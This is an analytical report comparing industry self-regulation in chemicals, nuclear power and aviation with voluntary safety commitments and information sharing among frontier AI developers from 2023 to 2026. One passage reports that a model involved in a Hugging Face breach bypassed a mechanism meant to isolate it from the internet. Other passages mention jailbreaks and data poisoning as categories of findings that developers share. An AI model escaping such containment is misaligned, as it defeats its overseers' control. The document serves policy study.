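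The same two economists found that membership reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that it prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66, which still implies savings of $180 million a year.

An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and may kill its workers, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. This may be why members used the programme's advice on accidents but not on pollution. If so, AI developers would be more likely to act on shared warnings about attacks on their own systems than on warnings about harm mainly to outsiders.

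### Outside auditors

The association began offering a voluntary peer review in 1996. In 2002 it announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member, and it required members to complete their first audits by the end of 2007. According to a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, the programme had also lost much of its purpose by 2002, because laws and regulations covered 75% of its original activities, up from 13% in 1988.

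King thought the reforms were working. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he says his research with Lenox helped bring them about, and reports that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. Two later studies compared members with non-members before and after certification became compulsory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

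The most likely reason is that auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. They did not certify that its emissions had fallen to any particular level, so a plant with good paperwork could pass without polluting any less. An AI developer could similarly pass an audit of its safety procedures without anyone having tested its models.

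Certification has nevertheless spread. Auditors now visit nearly 1,200 plants, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). Canada's chemical association has adopted the American model as its members' only route to certification, according to Chemical Processing's *ACC, Canada's CIAC Align Responsible Care Certifications* (2026). The council reports that its members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, but the programme's contribution to that cut can't be determined without figures for non-members.

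Expelling bad members may work better than auditing their paperwork. Lenox describes a comparison of four trade-association programmes covering more than 4,000 firms, in which the programmes that had expelled members avoided attracting the worst polluters. Four programmes are too few to be conclusive, and expulsion ends the scheme's monitoring of the company that most needs it. Antitrust law also makes it risky for an association to fine its members or organise a boycott of outsiders. The nuclear industry had stronger penalties because an insurer and a regulator could impose them.

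### How nuclear operators came to police each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel set up by President Carter recommended that the industry create a body to raise safety standards, according to Claims Journal (2010). The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and every US utility with a nuclear plant joined.

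INPO inspects each plant with teams that include engineers on loan from other operators, who know where staff at a badly run plant are likely to hide problems. It gives the plant a numerical grade and presents its findings to the company's chief executive. Chief executives see each other's grades, though the public does not, and none of them wants the lowest grade.

Operators face financial penalties as well as shame. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires each reactor site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance against damage on the site, under a rule it introduced after Three Mile Island. The industry's own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), sells this insurance only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums. A bad grade can therefore raise an operator's annual premium, and an operator that left INPO would lose its NEIL policy.

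In the earlier tipping-rule example, joining cost 6 and was worthwhile only once half the industry had joined. Insurance worth 6 to each member would remove that tipping point, so an operator would no longer need to guess what the others will do.

Insurance alone had not led nuclear operators to police each other. Trout notes that they already had liability insurance from American Nuclear Insurers before Three Mile Island. From 1975, federal law also required every operator to help pay for a major accident at any plant, but only after it had happened. Operators began to police each other once the Three Mile Island accident had happened and they were paying premiums in advance to an insurer they owned together. Trout concludes that insurers owned by their customers are better at solving this kind of collective problem. But the accident and the new insurer came at almost the same time, so the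 shock of the accident alone might have been enough.

INPO's last resort was to go to the regulator, the NRC. In March 1987, the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The owner's chief executive and chief operating officer left the following year. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, describes the institute's part in their removal. Trout, citing Rees, reports that INPO forced them out by leaking damaging information to the NRC. INPO seldom went to the regulator. King and Lenox counted two occasions when it had shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, one of which led to a shutdown. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and Trout emphasises that the threat of stricter regulation may be needed to sustain such a system.

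Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Its effect is harder to test than Responsible Care's because participation was complete. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in their draft that when almost every firm in an industry joins at once, researchers have no outsiders to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so some of the improvement would probably have happened without INPO.

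In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a White House commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation.

INPO's full membership is now in doubt because several nuclear startups are reluctant to join, as Camacho reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026). The new companies were not operating at the time of Three Mile Island, and an accident at one of their reactors would hurt the older operators too. President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC in May 2025, and the industry wants the agency to become more "deployment-oriented", as the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025) puts it. Speeding up the NRC would not necessarily weaken it, but INPO's threats would be less effective if operators came to doubt that the NRC would act on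 them.

### Aviation: reporting to an agency that cannot punish

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own crews, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

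The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited reports of near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the regulator that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the work to NASA, creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) calls it the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that is not a regulator.

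Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can file a report. NASA's analysts read it, may call the reporter for details, and then remove anything that would identify the people involved. They alert those who can fix urgent hazards, and they add a selection of reports to a public database. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

A reporter also gets something in return. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that:

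- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

Reporting a violation to NASA can spare a pilot the penalty, but the violation can still go on the pilot's record. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. A pilot who enters restricted airspace by mistake therefore has a strong reason to report it, while one who enters it deliberately gets no protection.

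This offer makes the participation problem much easier to solve than in the chemical and nuclear schemes. The system needs no minimum number of reporters, because the first pilot to report receives the same protection as later ones and a single report can reveal a problem such as a badly drawn chart. It also does not depend on airlines, because employees can report hazards that their employers would prefer to keep quiet.

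Nobody knows how many near misses occur, so the share reported to NASA cannot be worked out from the number of reports. Pilots who fear a penalty are also more likely to report than those who merely saw something odd. There is a better estimate for collisions with birds and other wildlife, which the FAA tracks separately. According to a study cited in the longer version of Wei and Heim (2025), an estimated 91% of those involving commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7%. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, which gives it several chances to hear about the same event.

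Wei and Heim argue that a single system can rarely serve both learning and punishment, because people stop reporting to an agency that may fine them. A regulator may also prefer not to hear about incidents that make its own work look bad. Aviation separates the two functions: NASA collects voluntary reports, while the FAA inspects airlines and enforces the rules. Proposals for a safe harbour for AI incidents borrow from this arrangement, but anonymity is harder to keep in a much smaller industry. An engineer who describes a fault in a frontier model may reveal the employer, and perhaps the team, even in an unsigned report.

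### What frontier AI shares with nuclear power

Frontier AI has even fewer firms than nuclear power had. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that international rules can concentrate on five to ten companies. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain involve only one to three firms, while each type of export-controlled nuclear-related equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. An AI counterpart of INPO could inspect every frontier developer in a year, and each developer would notice if another refused.

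*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws eight lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power, and argues that voluntary schemes can use companies' own expertise without burdening them excessively. It addresses most of its recommendations to industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. Trout thinks the Forum could be the beginning of an INPO for AI, but that it has a very long way to go.

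Rivalry is the largest obstacle to using the nuclear industry's peer inspections for AI. Nuclear utilities mostly sold electricity in their own regions, and King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between them. An operator in Georgia could teach one in Illinois to maintain its pumps without losing customers. But AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, and an engineer on loan from a competitor would learn trade secrets during an inspection. An AI scheme would probably have to employ its own inspectors, who would need some other way to keep up with the technology.

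AI is also a less settled technology than nuclear power. An INPO team can compare a reactor with decades of operating experience at similar plants. No AI company has more than a few years' experience with frontier models, as Trout observes. The industry has yet to agree on good practice, so two competent inspectors could give the same developer very different grades. A chief executive could then dismiss a bad grade as a difference of opinion, and an insurer would have little basis for using it to set a premium.

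The NRC licenses each US reactor and stations inspectors at the plant, and no US agency has comparable powers over AI. An AI version of INPO could tell a developer that its safeguards were poor, but it would have no comparable regulator to turn to if the developer ignored it.

Insurance could supply part of the missing pressure. Trout (2024) drew on the nuclear precedent in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, and in a later article proposed that the law require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through an insurer they own jointly. Developers would elect its board, which would give them some say over each other's safety. The insurer could make inspection a condition of a policy, as NEIL does.

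Insurers' influence over safety depends on the law requiring insurance. A nuclear operator needs insurance to keep its licence, but an AI developer that may operate uninsured can turn down a policy with strict conditions. Insurers would also struggle to set fair premiums without any record of AI catastrophes, and Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. Victims or the government would still bear part of any larger loss.

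### Are AI developers hostages of each other?

The case for an AI version of INPO is largely that AI developers share a reputation, so a developer that helps a careless rival also protects its own business. This is what Rees meant by calling nuclear operators hostages of each other. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. Chernobyl strengthened anti-nuclear movements as far away as Germany and Switzerland. The public is already pessimistic about AI, and Trout expects a disaster to draw enormous publicity and perhaps cause another "AI winter", a long period of low investment.

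When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer of its reactor, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to come out. To protect their common reputation, other nuclear operators pressed the two companies to settle. The episode is awkward evidence for self-policing, because the operators protected that reputation by keeping information from the public.

AI developers may not be in the same position. Customers can change their AI provider far more easily than a household can change the reactor that supplies its electricity, so a failure at one company may send business to its rivals. Trout accepts that the argument is weak for small and medium-sized accidents, for which several insurers already sell policies and developers have promised to cover some of their customers' losses. After a large accident, the government might rescue the industry instead of restricting it, particularly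 if officials regard AI as vital to national security. A developer that expects a rescue has less reason to worry about what its rivals do.

Which view is right probably depends on the accident. If an attacker uses one company's model to cause a blackout, and investigators find that the company lacked a safeguard every other company had, the public may blame that company alone. If the cause is a flaw common to all large models, no developer can credibly claim to be safe. Developers therefore share a stronger interest in exchanging information about common flaws than in correcting a rival's particular mistakes.

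Even a real shared interest may not produce safer behaviour. Chemical companies built Responsible Care because they believed the public judged them together, yet its members did not cut pollution any faster than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that this was because the companies were protecting a reputation, which they could also improve through public relations, whereas fishermen who overfish soon have fewer fish to catch. AI developers can also use public relations as a cheaper option as long as outsiders cannot measure how safe their models are.

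## Public safety commitments by AI developers, 2023 to 2026

AI developers have made three main rounds of safety promises to governments since 2023. Companies signed readily, but outsiders have found it hard to tell whether the signatories kept their promises.

| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023 | May 2024 | September 2026 |
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
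| Some that did not sign | xAI, all Chinese developers | Apple, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Amazon, Microsoft, all Chinese developers |
| Main promises | Test models, share information, protect models from theft, report publicly | Publish a safety framework and stay within its limits | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee |
| How outsiders can check | Read what companies choose to publish | See whether a framework exists | Mostly by relying on the auditor |

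### The White House commitments

The first seven companies to sign were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

Each company made eight promises. It would test its models before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks with other companies and governments. It would guard against theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. It would also label AI-generated content, publish its models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

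The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could sign without taking on any obligations. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

The White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action", and the companies intended to follow them until regulations covered the same issues. Nobody set up a way to monitor them in the meantime. O'Brien and Miller reported in July 2023 that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

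### Scoring the 16 companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept their commitments. They used the wording of the eight commitments to define 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

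The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13%), although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17% or 23%. The paper contains both figures because Palantir's score is zero in one place and full marks in another. Companies averaged 34% for encouraging outsiders to report flaws and 35% for red-teaming.

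Labelling AI-generated content had the highest average, at 92%, but half the companies mostly earned these points automatically because they made no models that produce sound or images. Without the four labelling indicators, the overall average falls to about 47%.

The scores for individual indicators reveal more about participation than the averages do:

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
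|---|---|
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report what models can do | 16 |
| Share non-public information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for all the risks listed in the commitments | 2 |

Every company met the first indicator by joining a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether members shared information about risks through the consortium, so they awarded no further point for sharing. Every company also described its models' capabilities, which helps to sell them, but far fewer published safety evaluations, which might put customers off.

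The 56% score for sharing with other companies excludes anything a company published. Meta claimed to have kept this promise by publicly releasing material about its models. Non-members can also read published material, but a company cannot safely publish a working jailbreak. The two companies that shared information with government, Anthropic and OpenAI, had signed agreements giving the institute direct access to their models.

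### Why Forum members scored higher

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. About 3 percentage points of this lead came from membership itself, because belonging to a forum that shares information about risks was one of the indicators.

The July 2023 signatories also scored higher, averaging 69% compared with 45% for the September group. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

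The two findings are nearly the same, however, because six of the seven July signatories were Forum members by the time of scoring. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September group's average. That is weak evidence, since Inflection is only one company and Microsoft had hired most of its staff in early 2024. Still, there is no sign in the scores that signing early mattered apart from what Forum members have in common. Forum members are mostly large companies that build frontier models, so they have more staff to write safety documents and more reason to write them.

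The Forum seems to have avoided the adverse selection found in Responsible Care. However, Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and scored them once, so their study cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. A company that had always tested its models got the same point as one that started because of its commitment.

### When silence scores zero

A company that kept a promise but published nothing about it scored zero. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their conduct, so a low score may reflect secrecy rather than neglect. This matters most for model weights, because a company with excellent security has good reason not to reveal the details to potential thieves. The 17% average therefore does not mean that companies left most of their models unprotected. But each of the three security measures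 in the rubric was disclosed by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

Eight of the 16 companies scored zero for encouraging people to report flaws. Secrecy is a poor excuse for these scores, because a reward for finding flaws works only if people know about it. The zeros are therefore better evidence of broken promises than the zeros for security, where companies have more reason to keep their work secret.

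Some scores were also too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company undermined it in other ways. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of some abuse.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what counts as keeping them, suit each company's business, and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months. Anthropic already had a web page matching its actions to its promises. Such a page is still the company's own account, but it gives outsiders specific statements to test.

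### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine had also signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies, including Nvidia, joined later.

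The UK government published the commitments, which were easier to check because each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that point.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in its 2025 review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten of the 16 original signatories (63%) were among them. This is higher than the 53% average for the White House commitments, but METR counted only one document per company, and publishing a framework is much easier than following it.

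The nine companies that signed both the White House and Seoul commitments averaged about 64% on Wang and colleagues' rubric, while the seven White House signatories that were not among the original Seoul signatories averaged about 39%. The companies that signed both therefore had better public records on average, partly because the Seoul commitments were aimed at frontier developers, and companies such as Adobe and Salesforce are not frontier developers.

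Each company set its own limits, so the strictness of its promise not to deploy a dangerous model depended on where it set them. A developer could also revise its framework later if a limit became inconvenient.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The commitment had narrow exceptions but did not depend on rivals doing the same. The policy's third version, from February 2026, dropped the company's unilateral commitments to pause.

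Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also pointed out that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no single company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing regular risk reports.

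The first of these arguments is the weakest-link problem again. Gan's model of racing labs also predicts that a voluntary pledge to go slowly will fail.

Critics reply that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would set a company back. A company that is far ahead can stop for a few months and lose little, so the promise is tested when rivals are close behind. An exception for competition therefore removes the promise when it is most needed. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without fixed limits, danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company", and cited the February decision among its reasons. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

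The change is also in tension with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks within the company's limits. That promise had no exception based on what other developers were doing.

### Can promises that depend on rivals work?

Suppose that six developers are each willing to pause under a different condition. The first will pause alone, the second once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the sixth, which waits for the other five. If the first developer pauses, all the others follow in turn.

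If the first company instead decides to wait for one other to pause, nobody pauses, even though the other five companies' conditions are unchanged. Yet if all six paused together, every company's condition would be met and none would restart. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described chains like this in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots while another, almost identical, does not.

Anthropic's decision would have done this kind of damage only if a second company was ready to follow it, and there was little sign of one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 already allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and remain more protective than the rival. The framework's rule would not, however, require OpenAI to do anything if a rival paused.

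Anthropic would probably have lost a great deal by keeping its original promise, without slowing any other developer. The promise still gave rivals and governments a specific commitment to build on, and it came from a company willing to go first, which is the hardest kind to find.

A conditional promise can support cooperation, but it must specify which rivals have to act and what they have to do, and someone must be able to check whether they have done it. A minimum participation clause in a treaty meets these requirements because anyone can count the signatures. The statement "We would slow down if others did" is too vague to meet them, so every company could make it and continue at full speed without breaking its word.

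According to TIME, Anthropic promised in its new policy to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It also promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Rivals could raise Anthropic's standards by raising their own, which is a form of cooperation. But Anthropic judges for itself whether the conditions are met. The condition about being ahead is especially weak when companies keep their newest models secret, because two close rivals could each honestly believe the other was ahead, and neither would have to delay.

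### "Pacing the Frontier"

In the stalled version of the six-company example, two developers could restart the chain by pausing on the same day. They would need a way to arrange this and check on each other. Competitors that privately agree to slow down also risk breaking antitrust law, which is a reason to involve a government.

On 28 July 2026, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter did not bind the signatories' employers to anything. They asked for a means of slowing down that no single company could supply, which fits Anthropic's argument that acting alone does not work.

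Employees' statements are useful because employees know how their companies behave under pressure. But an employee who signs a letter gives up much less than a company that delays a product. The number of signatures is therefore evidence of concern inside the companies, but only weak evidence of how many companies would accept a slower pace.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Hassabis had proposed such a body in July, modelled on the one through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

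In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply to all covered developers at once, so none would have to be the first to wait. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September, after that month's calls, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The agreement did not slow anyone down. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. Both had signed earlier commitments in 2023 and at Seoul, and in December 2026 Microsoft joined Anthropic, Google,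 Nvidia and OpenAI in signing the Dumfries House Principles, ten broad principles drafted after a meeting with King Charles. LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether those principles bind anyone.

The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the four "layers" that each company accepted:

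1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to stop them hacking other systems.
2. An internal team to make sure the controls work and to fix problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the teams and auditors.

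This goes further than the 2023 commitments in one important respect, because it has an outside auditor do the checking. But the auditor reports to the company's board, and the four layers don't require the company to publish the findings or share them with the other five signatories.

The wording also lets the company decide what its controls are intended to do, so an auditor could confirm that a weak control was working as designed. Outside certification of Responsible Care had a similar flaw.

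### Praise and criticism of the pact

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" but announced no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang described developers as "moving together as one", while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg more modestly called the pact "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

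Zuckerberg had a particular interest in praising the agreement because he reportedly drafted it. He began thinking about it during a state dinner the week before, according to a source quoted in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). A company that helps write its own obligations knows what it can comply with, so signing requires little of it. It is also likely to leave out anything burdensome.

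Deutscher (2026) pointed out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the promised practices were in place at the six companies before they signed. Good compliance would therefore be weak evidence that the pact had achieved much. The existing controls had also not always worked. A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that a model involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet. OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security months before the breach, according to a New York Times report that Duball cites. An internal team like the one in the second layer helps only if executives act on what it tells them.

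Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. He said that developers make the unsafe decisions and the public bears the consequences. Even Amodei, who signed, told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

The auditors have drawn criticism too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit them. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them, but the question is fair. Each company chooses its own auditor, so an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

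Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI, including the European Union's AI Act and American regulation of medical devices. He rates developers' voluntary commitments the weakest of the six, and identifies them as the one that governs the most capable systems. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgement. He also cautions that the weakness may have nothing to do with how advanced the models are, because the companies chose to make the commitments voluntary.

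### The first deadlines

The pact originally had no dates. In October, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, began following up on the pact. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but that the first official meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

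In December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding and Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, but neither reports a penalty for missing a deadline.

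The order is awkward because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to apply. The timetable is the only one of the five steps that the company has to announce, so it could meet every deadline and still give outsiders little more to examine than Wang and colleagues had.

The signed text includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but Trump still opposes federal legislation. The task force has until about 12 February 2027, 120 days after its October meeting, to decide how the government should handle AI. By then it should know whether the six companies met their deadlines, but probably not what the auditors found.

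## Shared testing and threat information in frontier AI

A signature on the Joint Commitment gives outsiders little information about any particular model. Developers share more specific information privately. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum send each other warnings, and several developers let government testers examine models before release. Both arrangements began as voluntary. In June 2026, however, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to two of its models, ten days after promising that the government's new review system would be voluntary.

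### What Forum members tell each other

Before the Frontier Model Forum had a formal agreement, it helped members warn each other about findings they were already publishing. The Forum says it alerted researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published threat reports. The March 2025 agreement set terms for sharing three categories of sensitive findings, and the sender gives up something different in each category.

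A report about a vulnerability, such as a jailbreak or data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), may expose a weakness in the sender's product. A report about a threat, such as an attacker's methods, mostly exposes the attacker. A report about a capability of concern, such as a new model's skill at hacking or at acting without human direction, shows rivals how advanced the sender's work is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, knowing how advanced rivals are can make the race more dangerous. Members therefore have the least reason to withhold threat reports and probably the most reason to withhold capability reports.

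The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reported that members had shared information in all three categories. The Forum had also drawn on the agreement in writing guidance on how models should respond to biology and cybersecurity questions whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses.

Neither the update nor the Forum's brief of May 2026 gave the number of reports. The Forum has also not disclosed which members sent them or what happens to a member that sends none. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had already noted how little the public knew about how the sharing worked. The Forum's account is consistent with all six firms contributing or with one firm supplying nearly everything. An inspector general had to count the contributions to AIS, the US government's feed of cyber threat indicators, before outsiders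 learned how much the feed depended on one member.

Meserole, the Forum's director, argues that channels for frontier AI risks should focus on signal rather than volume. That is a good reason not to judge the Forum by its number of reports, but the Forum could still publish how many of its six members had sent at least one useful report in each category during the year. A figure such as "five of six" would show whether members were free-riding without revealing technical secrets.

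### Who is outside

A developer can take part in one voluntary arrangement but not another. The table compares the Forum with the Joint Commitment of September 2026 and the testing agreements that the US Commerce Department had announced by May 2026.

| Developer | Forum | US testing agreement | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
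| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | No | No | No |

Sharing jailbreaks works almost as well without xAI. The six members can still fix their own models, although xAI may learn of a common flaw later. Members may also still get early warning of a new capability, as long as the first developer to reach it is a member and reports it.

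The gap matters much more where safety is a weakest-link good. If all six members refuse to help someone with a weapon or a cyberattack, that person can try a developer that received no warning or download an open model, whose weights anyone can copy. Meserole cites evidence that attackers have already used DeepSeek's models in cyberattacks.

For threats like these, members should sometimes want outsiders to free-ride. If a member discovers a way to get weapons advice from several companies' models, everyone is safer when xAI and DeepSeek fix it too, even if neither shares any information in return. But a warning detailed enough to help a developer fix the flaw may also help somebody exploit it. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, but has not said which. Chinese developers would be the hardest to include, because American developers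 accuse some of them of copying American models.

### Why distillation is easier to discuss

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Many uses of it are legitimate, but American developers object when others do it on a large scale and against their terms of service. In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic issued public warnings about such distillation within 11 days of one another. OpenAI's warning was a letter to a congressional committee on competition with China.

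There is no equally clear record of what Forum members tell each other about distillation, and the Forum's three published categories do not mention it. But developers have a strong commercial reason to share this information. If Anthropic blocks a company copying its model, the company can copy OpenAI's instead, and the result will still compete with Anthropic. Suppose a successful copy would cost Anthropic $100 million in sales, and warning OpenAI lowers the chance of success from 50% to 40%. The warning would then save Anthropic an expected $10 million in sales and take a few days of an analyst's time.

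A warning about a safety flaw benefits the sender much less. If Anthropic tells OpenAI that a jailbreak works on OpenAI's model, most of the benefit goes to OpenAI and to the people an attacker might have harmed. Anthropic might even have won customers if OpenAI had suffered an embarrassing failure. A company that alleges copying also blames somebody else and suggests that its own model is worth copying, whereas a company that reports a safety flaw may have to admit a fault of its own.

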